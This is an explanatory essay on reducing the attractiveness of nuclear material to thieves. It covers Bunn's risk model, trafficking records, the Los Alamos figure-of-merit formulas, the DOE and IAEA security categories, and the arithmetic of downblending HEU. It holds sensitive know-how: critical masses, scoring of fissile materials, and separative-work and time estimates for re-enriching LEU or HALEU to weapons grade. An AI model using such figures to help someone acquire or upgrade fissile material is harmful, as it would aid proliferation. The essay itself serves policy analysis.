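# Making nuclear material less worth stealing, and whether the same can be done for AI model weights

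## What a thief of nuclear material needs, and where attractiveness comes in

Nuclear security protects nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. Most of it is guards, fences, vaults and careful bookkeeping, which make theft harder. A second approach changes the material so that a thief who gets past the guards gains little. Specialists call this reducing the material's attractiveness, which means its usefulness to a thief who wants to make a nuclear explosive. For decades governments have diluted uranium, redesigned reactor fuel and treated surplus plutonium partly for this reason. The same question has since come up in artificial intelligence, where the target of theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. A developer might likewise try to make a stolen copy worth less than the original.

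### Fissile material and enrichment

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by a neutron and release more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. In practice this means either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are versions of one element that differ in weight). Neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, requires an industrial plant, nowadays usually one with thousands of centrifuges, because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it leaves the reactor in intensely radioactive used fuel. Separating it from that fuel requires a different industrial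 facility, called a reprocessing plant.

By international convention, uranium with 20 per cent or more uranium-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Anything above the natural level but below 20 per cent is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors run on LEU of 3 to 5 per cent. The upper part of the LEU range is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU); some sources set its lower limit at 5 per cent and others at 10. Weapons-grade uranium is HEU of about 90 per cent or more, and weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7 per cent of the isotope plutonium-240. "Weapons-grade" describes the material weapon states prefer to use, not the minimum needed for a weapon. The broader term "weapons-usable" covers plutonium and HEU generally, as Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* explains. Whether 20 per cent is the right threshold is disputed.

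The simplest way to compare these materials is by bare critical mass, the mass that just sustains a chain reaction as a sphere with nothing around it. The textbook values are roughly 50 kg for weapons-grade uranium metal and 10 kg for weapons-grade plutonium. For uranium enriched to 20 per cent, the value is several hundred kilograms, and at the enrichment of ordinary power-reactor fuel, the metal by itself has no critical mass at all. These values are useful for comparison but are not the amounts in a weapon. They show that dilution works by turning uranium from a load one person could carry into a load for a truck, and then into something that will not explode in any quantity. Official ratings either combine critical mass with heat and radiation in a single score, the figure of merit, or sort material into security categories that determine how strongly its owner must guard it.

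### Why the obstacle differs for a group and for a state

A sub-state group, meaning a terrorist or criminal group without a state's laboratories and enrichment plants, cannot make HEU or plutonium. It has to steal the material, buy it from someone who did, or persuade a government to hand it over. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from a Vienna non-proliferation research centre, Lackner and Kara (2025) write that access to material is generally accepted as the main bottleneck for such a group. They write that it probably could not build a modern weapon, but might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public.

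The remaining steps are still hard. In 2006, the American researchers Bunn and Wier thought a nuclear attack might be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group would fail once it had enough material. This is why so much of the policy effort focuses on the material, because getting it is the one step that a group cannot complete through patience and cleverness.

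A state with its own enrichment or reprocessing plants can make the material it needs. It has to build and run the plants without being discovered, and withstand inspections, sanctions or military attack if it is. Iran is the current example. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, lost access to the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) still could not verify the location or condition of 440 kg of HEU. Diluting somebody else's research-reactor fuel doesn't address this problem, and a state with centrifuges could enrich diluted uranium again.

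The two cases overlap somewhat. Ford and Schuller's *Controlling Threats to Nuclear Security* (1997), a study for the US National Defense University, treats smuggling in its foreword as a possible shortcut for states as well. Still, reducing attractiveness mainly guards against groups that must use what they steal more or less as they find it.

### Three aims of protection

One way to protect nuclear material is to keep thieves from reaching it, with guards, vaults, staff vetting and the closing of badly defended sites. Another is to stop a thief before he finishes, with police stings, border detectors and intelligence work. A theft takes time, especially when an insider carries material out in small amounts, and the material must then be transported, perhaps sold, and made into a device. Ford and Schuller treat this whole sequence as a process with parts that investigators can identify and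 interrupt.

Thieves are much harder to stop once the material has left the site. Bunn (2006) points out in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that the owner of a guarded stockpile knows where it is, whereas stolen material could be anywhere. Enough material for a bomb would fit in a briefcase, its radiation is weak and hard to detect, and smugglers can choose a border crossing without detectors.

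The remaining aim is to leave the thief with little of value if he succeeds, and this is where attractiveness comes in. Making material less attractive works even if nobody notices the theft. LEU fuel taken from a reactor store is still LEU if guards and border checks fail to stop the thief. But the owner has to be willing to change the material before it is stolen, and can do nothing about material that has already gone. In practice the aims overlap, since a thief who needs several hundred kilograms instead of 50 will also find it harder to get out of the building.

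### Bunn's model of the risk

The same article by Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, gives a way of seeing how much each aim might contribute. Some earlier models had let the risk rise in proportion to the number of facilities or the quantity of material. Bunn assumed that a small number of groups make a small number of attempts, and that each attempt has to get through several stages in turn. The chance that one attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is then a product:

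chance per attempt = chance of acquiring the material × chance of turning it into a working explosive × chance of delivering and detonating it

The first term is a sum over four routes. In Bunn's numerical example, a group chooses theft by outsiders 20 per cent of the time and succeeds in 20 per cent of those attempts. The two figures are 30 and 30 per cent for theft by insiders, 30 and 20 per cent for the black market, and 20 and 5 per cent for a gift from a state. Multiplying the two figures for each route gives 0.04, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.01, which add up to 0.20.

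| Factor | Value in Bunn's example | How attractiveness bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able and willing to try | 2 | Weakly: a group may drop the idea if usable material looks out of reach |
| Chance that a group makes an attempt in a given year | 0.3 | Indirectly: poor prospects discourage attempts |
| Chance of acquiring the material, over all four routes | 0.20 | Somewhat: a heavier or more radioactive load is harder to take |
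| Chance of turning it into a working explosive | 0.4 | Directly |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 0.7 | Hardly at all |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the article does not use the term "attractiveness". Bunn says that groups probably behave opportunistically, trying more often when success looks likely, which supports the entry for yearly attempts.

With these values, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. Two groups that each try with probability 0.3 a year make 0.6 attempts a year on average, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4 per cent. Over ten years, the risk is about 29 per cent.

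Halving the chance of turning the material into a working explosive, the factor that attractiveness affects most directly, would reduce the risk nearly as much as a whole package of better site security that Bunn considers. If changes to the material cut that chance from 0.4 to 0.2 and nothing else changed, the chance per attempt would drop to 0.028, the yearly risk to about 1.7 per cent and the ten-year risk to about 16 per cent. Bunn's package halves the chance that outsider and insider thefts succeed, cuts black-market success by 40 per cent and reduces yearly attempts by a fifth, which brings the ten-year risk down to 14 per cent.

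This follows from the multiplication, however, and doesn't show that halving the factor is feasible or cheap. Halving any other factor would have the same effect. The example also assumes that the change reaches everything a thief might take. Bunn stresses that thieves prefer the weakest site, and they could just as easily prefer the most useful material. If half the world's vulnerable HEU became LEU and every group went after the other half, the factor would stay at 0.4. Diluting most of a single site's stock may also reduce the risk very little, because Bunn reckons that a site with material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with material for ten.

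Bunn's inputs are judgements. He calls the values one plausible estimate, says that nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and reports that informed observers had put the ten-year probability of an attack on a major city anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. He concedes that his figures for the black-market success rate and the share of groups that would approach a state may be too high. If the known attempts were the only ones, a group's yearly chance of trying would be 10 to 20 per cent instead of 30, and the ten-year risk would be roughly 11 to 21 per cent. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation detailed and plausible but favoured a probability an order of magnitude lower, because fissile material is so evidently hard to acquire. The model cannot settle that disagreement, but it is useful for tracing how a change in one factor affects the rest. The 29 per cent deserves much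 less trust than the model's structure.

### What the records of theft and seizure show

Some of these judgements should be checkable against experience. States report thefts, losses, smuggling, attempted sales and stray material to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, the main official record. It listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 had a likely connection with trafficking or malicious use.

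Very few of these incidents involved bomb material. Only about 14 per cent involved nuclear material of any kind, which includes natural and depleted uranium. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Even the figure of 359 is too high, because the IAEA's definition of that group includes fraud, such as selling harmless material as uranium.

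Few cases involving HEU or plutonium have been recorded, and sources differ slightly on the number. Bunn cites 18 seizures that the states concerned had confirmed to the IAEA by 2005. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* lists 12 incidents with enriched uranium and two with plutonium from 1993 onwards. The later total is lower, probably because it covers only cases tied to trafficking or malicious intent. Physics Today reports that most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. Most seizures were therefore far below a bare critical mass of 10 or 50 kg. This is somewhat reassuring, though a seized gram may be all the seller had or a sample of something larger.

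The database is incomplete. Reporting is voluntary, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The count rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older events. Annual changes in the count are therefore a poor measure of how much theft is occurring. No one knows how many sales have succeeded, either.

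The last gap matters most for Bunn's black-market figure. None of the HEU or plutonium cases known when he wrote appeared to involve a real buyer, and none of the confirmed thefts appeared to have been committed by terrorists. He took this as a sign that thieves and buyers have great trouble finding each other, but he also allowed that the thieves with real buyers may be the ones who never get caught.

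## Rating how useful a material would be to a thief

Bunn's model uses a single number, 0.4, for the chance that a group turns stolen material into a working explosive. The real chance depends on what the group stole. Metal is more convenient than oxide, and uranium enriched to 93 per cent is far more useful than uranium enriched to 20 per cent. A government that wants to match its security to these differences first has to decide which adversary to plan for, and what form and quantity of material that adversary could obtain. It can then score the material and decide how heavily to guard it.

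### The adversary and what he would hold

A team around Charles Bathke of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has done much of the public work on scoring. *Material Attractiveness and Why It Is Important* (Bathke, 2014) counts the time and difficulty of getting a material into usable form as part of its attractiveness, so the same material can be attractive to one adversary and nearly useless to another.

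The adversaries that matter most are sub-state groups and states. In *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with a MOX Fuel*, Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009) assume that a sub-state group would accept any nuclear yield, because even a poor device would usually far exceed a conventional bomb. A state is more likely to want material that gives a higher yield and is easy to work with. They advise protecting each material according to whichever of the two adversaries would find it more attractive. They also complain that people use "proliferation resistance" for features that only hinder thieves, when the term properly describes obstacles to a state misusing its own plants.

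The form of the material can matter as much as the adversary. A state with a reprocessing plant can separate out the plutonium, so the relevant score is that of the purified element, but a thief without such a plant has to use the mixture he took. Bathke, Sleaford and colleagues (2010) give an extreme case in *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with Thorium/Uranium and Uranium*, which is the mostly thorium fuel of a proposed Indian reactor. If the used fuel is turned into metal without purification, it has no bare critical mass, so its score is minus infinity. Once separated, the uranium and most of the plutonium in the same fuel score in the top band.

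### The figure of merit

The team's score is the figure of merit. The version for sub-state groups, which also covers technically advanced states and most less advanced ones, is:

FOM₁ = 1 − log₁₀ [ M/800 + M·h/4500 + (M/50) × (D/500)^(1/log₁₀ 2) ]

M is the bare critical mass of the metal in kilograms, and h is the heat it gives off in watts per kilogram. D is the radiation dose rate, in rad per hour, one metre from a piece weighing a fifth of M (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Raising any of them increases the sum in the brackets and lowers the score. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in the sum lowers the score by one point.

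The first term represents size, because a material with a large critical mass makes a bulky device that is hard to move. The second covers heat, which affects how stable a device would be and how long it would keep. The third covers the difficulty of approaching and handling radioactive material. Its exponent is about 3.32, chosen so that a rise in dose from 500 to 1,000 rad per hour multiplies the term by ten and takes a full point off the score. At low doses the term is negligible. It includes the factor M/50 because a larger load of poorer material requires more handling, and so more exposure.

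The team chose the constants so that materials at accepted limits score close to 1. The 800 comes from the critical mass of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. The 4,500 comes from plutonium with 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope so hot that spacecraft use it as a heat source. The 500 is the dose rate at which the team counts material as protected by its own radiation.

A score above 2 means the material is "preferred" (high attractiveness), which the team equates with level B on the DOE's scale. Material scoring between 1 and 2 is "attractive" (medium, level C), material between 0 and 1 is "unattractive" (low, level D), and material below 0 has very low attractiveness (level E). Bathke warns that "unattractive" material may still be usable in a weapon, whereas King, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *The application of a figure of merit for nuclear explosive utility*, label everything below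 1 "unusable".

Uranium shows how the formula works. For HEU enriched to 93 per cent, Bathke gives a critical mass of 51.8 kg and a heat output of 0.079 watts for that mass. The size term is 51.8/800 = 0.0648, the heat term is about 0.00002, and the dose term is too small to matter. The logarithm of 0.0648 is −1.19, so the score is 2.19. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent has a critical mass of 771.8 kg. Its size term is 0.965, the logarithm is −0.02, and the score is 1.02. Bathke's printed scores are each 0.01 lower, at 2.18 and 1.01, probably because of rounding.

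Only critical mass affects the score for these two materials. Diluting uranium from 93 to 20 per cent enrichment makes its critical mass about fifteen times larger and lowers the score by a little over one point. The formula's border for "attractive" comes from the existing definition of LEU, which is why 20 per cent enriched uranium lands almost exactly on it. The figure of merit therefore cannot show that 20 per cent is the right place for the line.

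The second version is for a small number of less advanced states that want a reliably high yield. Some plutonium isotopes split without being struck and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. A state with simple technology that needs a predictable weapon has to worry about this, so the formula gains a term for S, the number of such neutrons per second per kilogram:

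FOM₂ = 1 − log₁₀ [ M/800 + M·h/4500 + M·S/(6.8 × 10⁶) + (M/50) × (D/500)^(1/log₁₀ 2) ]

The table gives Bathke's values for the first version. The last column applies the second version to the same published data.

| Material | Bare critical mass (kg) | Heat of that mass (watts) | FOM₁, as published | FOM₂, worked from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 20% uranium-235 | 771.8 | 0.015 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
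| HEU, 93% | 51.8 | 0.079 | 2.18 | 2.2 |
| Uranium-233, nearly pure | 15.3 | 4.6 | 2.69 | 2.7 |
| Weapons-grade plutonium | 10.5 | 23.5 | 2.73 | 1.9 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 14.4 | 257 | 2.13 | 1.0 |
| Plutonium with 80% plutonium-238 | 9.7 | 4,390 | 1.01 | 0.4 |

The scores for reactor-grade plutonium, the kind found in used power-reactor fuel, explain a long dispute over whether it is useful for weapons. Under the second formula it scores 0.97, just inside the "unattractive" band. Bathke and colleagues suspect that people who call it useless have applied the neutron problem to every possible adversary. For a group that would accept any yield, it scores 2.13 under the first formula, about the same as HEU, so the team wants all security planning to use that formula.

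The arithmetic behind these scores is easy to repeat, but the choice of terms and constants rests on judgement. Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the formulas and agreed that they capture the dominant factors as well as an unclassified formula can, but outsiders cannot check that opinion. The score also omits much that a thief would care about. King and colleagues list the difficulty of handling the material during theft, transporting it and converting it, as well as the amount available. They conclude that no single number yet measures overall attractiveness.

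### Scores for reprocessing products and thorium fuels

The team built the score mainly to test claims about new fuel cycles. Conventional reprocessing yields separated plutonium, the most worrying product of civilian nuclear power. Engineers have proposed processes that leave the plutonium mixed with something else, hoping the mixture would be useless to a thief.

Most of the mixtures helped little. Plutonium extracted together with neptunium, a neighbouring element, scored the same as plutonium alone. Also including americium and curium lowered the score at first, because curium gives off a lot of heat. But the two isotopes responsible have half-lives of 163 days and 18 years, so the heat fades and the score rises again. The protection is weakest for old fuel, which many countries have in storage.

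Uranium works better as a diluent, but Bathke and colleagues found that, for fuel that had seen typical use and cooled for ten years, the mixture had to contain about 80 per cent uranium before plutonium scored below 1. According to Bathke, the French company AREVA had at first claimed that a half-and-half mixture was unattractive. Another option is to leave in some of the lanthanides, a group of elements that form when fuel atoms split. Keeping a fifth of the lanthanides in the used fuel would be enough to bring the plutonium and the heavy elements that accompany it below 1. But the fuel factory would most likely have to remove the lanthanides before making new fuel, and the material would then lose its protection there.

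Reusing plutonium once in mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel consumes about 30 per cent of it and hardly changes the quality of the rest. The attractiveness score fell from 2.49 to 2.23 for plutonium from lightly used fuel and from 1.99 to 1.87 for plutonium from heavily used fuel. The paper's conclusion calls the result "high" attractiveness, although 1.87 is in the medium band.

Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction itself, but in a reactor it turns into uranium-233, which can. Bathke and colleagues rate uranium-233 as one of the most attractive materials of all, with a critical mass of about 15 kg, less than a third of that of HEU. Their finding contradicts a US bill of 2010, the Thorium Energy Security Act, which declared that an advanced thorium cycle would leave no weapons-usable material in the used fuel. Mixing natural or depleted uranium into the fresh fuel makes the uranium-233 unattractive,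 but the added uranium breeds more plutonium. Fast reactors, which can burn plutonium or breed it, had a similar weakness. In a uranium blanket around the core, plutonium-239 could reach 97.4 per cent of the heavy elements formed there, which is purer than weapons-grade plutonium.

An adversary with a chemical plant can separate plutonium from uranium, thorium or lanthanides, because they are different elements. Separating uranium-235 or uranium-233 from uranium-238 would require an enrichment plant instead. Bathke and colleagues name dilution of uranium with uranium-238 as the one exception to the rule that purification can make a diluted material attractive again. This difference is the main reason dilution has become standard practice for HEU and has no equally good counterpart for plutonium.

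The team found no "silver bullet." *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, the journal version of the work published in 2012, concludes that no fuel cycle justifies relaxing either international inspections or physical protection. The scores support part of this conclusion, since every cycle the team examined contains attractive material at some stage, but the rest is a policy position. Bathke lists preventing reductions in existing security requirements among the aims of the work, so a recommendation against reductions is unsurprising. The team still thinks differences between attractive materials matter, since it writes that industry should prefer a process whose product scores 1.1 to one whose product scores 2.5.

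### Why denaturing disappointed

Denaturing means adding an isotope of the same element that gives off heat or radiation, which makes the material harder to work with. Its advantage is that a thief cannot chemically remove plutonium-238 from plutonium, just as he cannot chemically remove uranium-238 from uranium. Reactor operators could also produce plutonium-238 inside the fuel by adding a little americium to the fresh fuel, without a separate mixing step. The idea dates from the start of the atomic age. Bathke quotes *Time* magazine saying in April 1946 that denatured plutonium would not explode. Among later advocates, the Japanese researcher Saito called plutonium with 6 per cent or more plutonium-238 proliferation resistant, and Ronen said that a tenth of a per cent of americium would be enough to stop anyone building a bomb.

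Lloyd and Goddard (2019), in *Figure of Merit Analysis of Proliferation Resistant Plutonium and Uranium*, suggest that more resistant materials might also allow lighter international inspections, and that the IAEA could use the saved resources elsewhere.

Bathke's team estimated that plutonium would need to contain about 80 per cent plutonium-238, rather than 6, to be unattractive to a thief. Typical reactor-grade plutonium gives off 257 watts per critical mass and still scores above 2. Plutonium at the border of "attractive" gives off about seventeen times as much heat, or 4,400 watts. The plutonium in used fuel contains at most about 8 per cent plutonium-238, which lowers its attractiveness only from high to medium. Bathke and colleagues note that nobody has identified a lasting source of enough plutonium-238 to reach 80 per cent.

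The advocates are right that denaturing could hinder one adversary, a less advanced state that needs a dependable high yield, because 8 per cent is enough to bring plutonium below 1 under the second formula. But such a state is very different from the thief whom guards have to stop.

They could also object that the 80 per cent figure is an assumption of the formula, not a result, because the team used it to set the heat constant. That objection has some force, but the figure agrees with IAEA practice, which exempts plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238 from its categories, and with a 1997 DOE assessment that almost any other mixture of plutonium isotopes can be made to explode. The evidence behind that assessment is not public, but the published evidence against it is also limited. Lloyd and Goddard acknowledge that the earlier study of their mixtures considered only heat and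 only one simple weapon design. Anyone deciding how to guard plutonium has good reason to adopt the more pessimistic view, because wrongly assuming that a mixture can't be made to explode could leave usable material badly protected.

Radiation can also be a weak deterrent. Uranium-233 from thorium fuel comes with some uranium-232, typically 700 to 1,000 parts per million, whose decay products emit penetrating gamma rays. India's atomic energy chief, Srikumar Banerjee, told Bathke in 2010 that this contamination made the uranium unusable for weapons. But Bathke and colleagues found the uranium highly attractive even at 3,200 parts per million, and called the dose "only a nuisance" to an adversary who did not care about his long-term health. Lloyd and Goddard report that the attractiveness of their uranium mixtures fell rapidly as the decay products built up. The two results need not conflict,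 since the effect depends on how much uranium-232 is added.

### Two official tables

The people who guard nuclear sites look material up in a table rather than calculate a figure of merit for each container. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the American weapons laboratories, sets out its version in *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), an order it amended in April 2024. The table grades material by form and purity into five attractiveness levels, A to E. The quantity at each level determines the security category, from I, the most strictly guarded, to IV.

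| DOE level | Typical material | Plutonium: where Categories I / II / III begin (kg) | Uranium-235: where Categories I / II / III begin (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount is I | Any amount is I |
| B | Metal parts, ingots, directly convertible material | 2 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 5 / 1 / 0.4 |
| C | Oxides, fuel elements, alloys, stronger solutions | 6 / 2 / 0.4 | 20 / 6 / 2 |
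| D | Weak solutions, poor residues, uranium fluorides of 20 to 50% | none / 16 / 3 | none / 50 / 8 |
| E | Highly irradiated material; all uranium below 20% | Always IV | Always IV |

Only the uranium-235 in uranium counts toward its weight. For sites that hold several forms of material, DOE converts amounts between levels. A kilogram of uranium-235 at level C counts as a quarter of a kilogram at level B, and a kilogram of plutonium at level C counts as a third. Small stocks are added together if a thief could credibly collect them, so an operator cannot avoid a category by spreading material over several rooms.

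The IAEA's categories are older and simpler. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, traces the agency's protection guidance back to 1972; the fifth revision, from 2010, is still the current one. A sixth is in preparation, according to GRS's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a status page of the German reactor-safety organisation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, reprints the table in NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*:

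| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium of 10% to just under 20% | none | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium above natural but below 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

The form of a material doesn't affect its category in the IAEA table, except that used fuel can drop one category while its radiation stays above a set level. Two kilograms of plutonium, for example, are Category I whether they are metal or oxide.

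Suppose a store holds 10 kg of uranium-235 as oxide enriched to 93 per cent. The IAEA table puts it in Category I because the amount exceeds 5 kg. DOE places oxide at level C, where Category I starts at 20 kg, so the same store is Category II. If the owner dilutes the uranium to 19.75 per cent while keeping all 10 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA category falls one step, to II, and the DOE category falls two, to IV, the lowest.

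Both differences come from what each system gives credit for. DOE gives credit for the work of turning oxide into metal, and the IAEA gives none. DOE also gives full credit for being below 20 per cent enrichment, however narrowly and in any quantity. In this example, oxide at just over 20 per cent would be DOE Category II and oxide at 19.75 per cent is Category IV, yet the critical mass of the uranium hardly changes between the two. Edwin Lyman, an American critic of HALEU policy, has proposed a separate category for material of this kind. *Graded safeguards*, a paper from Los Alamos and DOE, acknowledges the general problem that the guidance on attractiveness levels is "sometimes based on arbitrary criteria".

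### From a lower rating to fewer guards

Each category has its own security requirements. The international convention on protecting nuclear material, as reproduced in US regulations on FindLaw, sets minimum rules for storage during international transport. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. For Category II, the area must also have a barrier with few entrances and be watched constantly by guards or electronic devices. Category I also requires vetted staff, and guards in close contact with a response force. At its own Category I and II sites, DOE requires that the people who account for the material be independent of those who run the plant. The sites must also test their guards, barriers and accounting together at least once a year.

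Much of this cost is wages, which an owner pays for as long as the material stays. Moving a stock from Category I to Category III therefore saves money every year. DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August, explicitly ties security funding and personnel to risk. The saving gives owners a reason to dilute or remove material they might otherwise keep out of habit.

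Reducing the guard can also cancel the gain in safety. In Bunn's example, the chance of success per attempt was 0.056, the product of several factors, including 0.20 for acquiring the material and 0.4 for making it explode. Suppose a treatment halves the second of these, and the owner then reduces the guard until the first doubles to 0.40. The product is 0.056 again, so the owner has saved on wages without making the public any safer. Cancelling the whole gain would take drastic cuts, however. Theft by outsiders and insiders makes up 0.13 of the 0.20, so if the other routes were unchanged, thieves would have to succeed about two and a half times as often.

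Much smaller cuts in security can cancel the benefit of treatment when the rating overstates that benefit. If an operator denatures plutonium and believes it is useless to a thief, but has lowered the second factor only from 0.4 to 0.35, a rise in the first factor from 0.20 to 0.23 cancels the benefit. This supports the Bathke team's caution better than the scores alone do. Their objection to relaxed security is most persuasive for materials that still score above 1 after treatment, which include nearly all the separated plutonium products they examined.

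The argument is weaker where the treatment works. If a group without an enrichment plant has almost no chance of making an explosive from the diluted uranium, the product stays close to zero even with a light guard, and the money for a heavy guard would do more good at a site that still holds HEU. Bathke and colleagues accept Category III for used fuel while its radiation is strong, but would keep Category I for the plants that reprocess it and make new fuel. Whether a lower category improves security overall therefore depends partly on where the savings go, since an owner who keeps them has no particular reason to spend them on security at another owner's site.

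## Diluting highly enriched uranium

Downblending means mixing HEU with uranium of lower enrichment to obtain LEU. A plant converts the two materials to the same chemical form, usually a liquid or a gas, mixes them in measured amounts and sends the product to be made into fuel. The case for a lower security category is stronger for diluted uranium than for any other treated material. The technique is old and fairly easy, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which HEU to give up and who should get the LEU.

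### From surplus stock to verified product

An owner dilutes HEU only after declaring it surplus, but not all surplus HEU is diluted. In 2005 the United States released 200 tonnes from its weapons reserve. According to *Nuclear Fuel* (August 2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, 160 tonnes of this went to naval reactors and 20 tonnes to research reactors and medical isotopes. Those 180 tonnes were to stay HEU until used, and only the other 20 tonnes were to be downblended.

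The owner then chooses a diluent. Natural uranium is the obvious choice, but depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment plants, also works. Impurities such as uranium-234 can complicate the choice. HEU contains a little of this lighter isotope, which enrichment concentrates along with uranium-235, and fuel makers set limits on it. Russia therefore diluted its weapons uranium with uranium enriched to about 1.5 per cent, which it made from depleted uranium that contained very little uranium-234.

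The target enrichment depends on the customer. For power-reactor fuel, a common target is 4.95 per cent. Research reactors and many new reactor designs use HALEU at 19.75 per cent, although specialists disagree about whether that is low enough to make it useless to a thief.

If the dilution is part of an international agreement, the other side will want proof. An inspector can measure the flow and enrichment of the HEU going in, the diluent going in and the product coming out. Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the product should equal the total in the two inputs. American monitors had instruments on the pipes of Russian blending plants for this purpose. Inspectors can confirm this way that HEU went in and LEU came out, but not whether the HEU came from a warhead or how much more the owner has kept. Many stocks get no outside check. The International Panel on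 Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that the American HEU waiting for dilution is not under international safeguards, so outsiders have to rely on the government's figures.

### The mass balance

The quantities follow from the fact that mixing preserves both the total uranium and the total uranium-235. Suppose H tonnes of HEU with a uranium-235 fraction x_H meet D tonnes of diluent with a fraction x_D, and the blend weighs B tonnes and has a fraction x_B. Then:

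B = H + D

B·x_B = H·x_H + D·x_D

Eliminating D gives the amount of product:

B = H × (x_H − x_D) / (x_B − x_D)

Blending one tonne of HEU at 90 per cent with natural uranium at 0.711 per cent to reach a target of 4.95 per cent gives a product mass of B = (0.90 − 0.00711) / (0.0495 − 0.00711) = 0.89289 / 0.04239, or 21.1 tonnes, so the plant has to add 20.1 tonnes of natural uranium. For a target of 19.75 per cent, the denominator is 0.19039, so the product is 4.7 tonnes and the plant adds 3.7 tonnes.

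| Diluent | Product per tonne of 90% HEU, at 4.95% | Product per tonne of 90% HEU, at 19.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium, 0.3% | 19.3 tonnes | 4.6 tonnes |
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 21.1 tonnes | 4.7 tonnes |
| Slightly enriched uranium, 1.5% | 25.7 tonnes | 4.8 tonnes |

The choice of diluent makes a noticeable difference for power-reactor fuel and almost none for HALEU.

Nuclear News' *Savannah River Site could produce 3.1 MT of HALEU* (2025) gives figures for dilution in practice. Between 2003 and 2011, the site, a government nuclear complex in South Carolina, turned about 14.9 tonnes of HEU into 301 tonnes of LEU at 4.95 per cent enrichment, or 20.2 tonnes of LEU per tonne of HEU. If the diluent was natural uranium, the HEU's average enrichment was about 86 per cent.

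The same site's newer plan has a very different ratio. It would mix 2.2 tonnes of HEU with natural uranium to make 3.1 tonnes of HALEU, or 1.4 tonnes of HALEU per tonne of HEU. Even if the HALEU is enriched to 19.75 per cent, the HEU can average only about 28 per cent. At that level, the HEU contains roughly 0.6 tonnes of uranium-235, while the same weight of 90 per cent material would contain nearly 2 tonnes. Governments report their progress in tonnes of HEU, so their totals can combine materials that differ greatly in value to a thief.

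### How much work it takes to reverse

A state with centrifuges can separate the isotopes again. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort. When an enrichment plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, the depleted leftover, the work is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

The x values are uranium-235 fractions, and the function V assigns a value to each enrichment. The separative work is the value the plant adds by separating one stream into two. The feed and tails quantities follow from the mass balance: F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

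Making one kilogram of HEU at 90 per cent from LEU at 4.95 per cent, with tails at the natural level, takes 21.06 kg of feed and leaves 20.06 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 4.869 for the tails and 2.662 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.758 + 97.69 − 56.08, or about 43 SWU of work. The table also converts the results into time for a plant of 50,000 SWU a year, GAO's figure for each cascade, or linked group, of 120 large centrifuges that the United States plans to install in Ohio.

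| Starting material | Tails | Feed per kg of 90% HEU | SWU per kg | Time for such a plant to make one tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 | 3.9 years |
| LEU, 4.95% | 0.711% | 21.1 kg | 43 | 10 months |
| HALEU, 19.75% | 0.711% | 4.7 kg | 16 | 4 months |

The times are for a plant running at full capacity and leave out the time needed to rearrange a cascade to make HEU. Because of the assumption about tails, the last two rows exactly reverse downblending with natural uranium, and the plant recovers the original kilogram of HEU and the original diluent. If the plant stripped the tails to 0.3 per cent, it would need less feed but more separative work, for a total of 56 SWU starting from 4.95 per cent or 19 SWU starting from 19.75 per cent.

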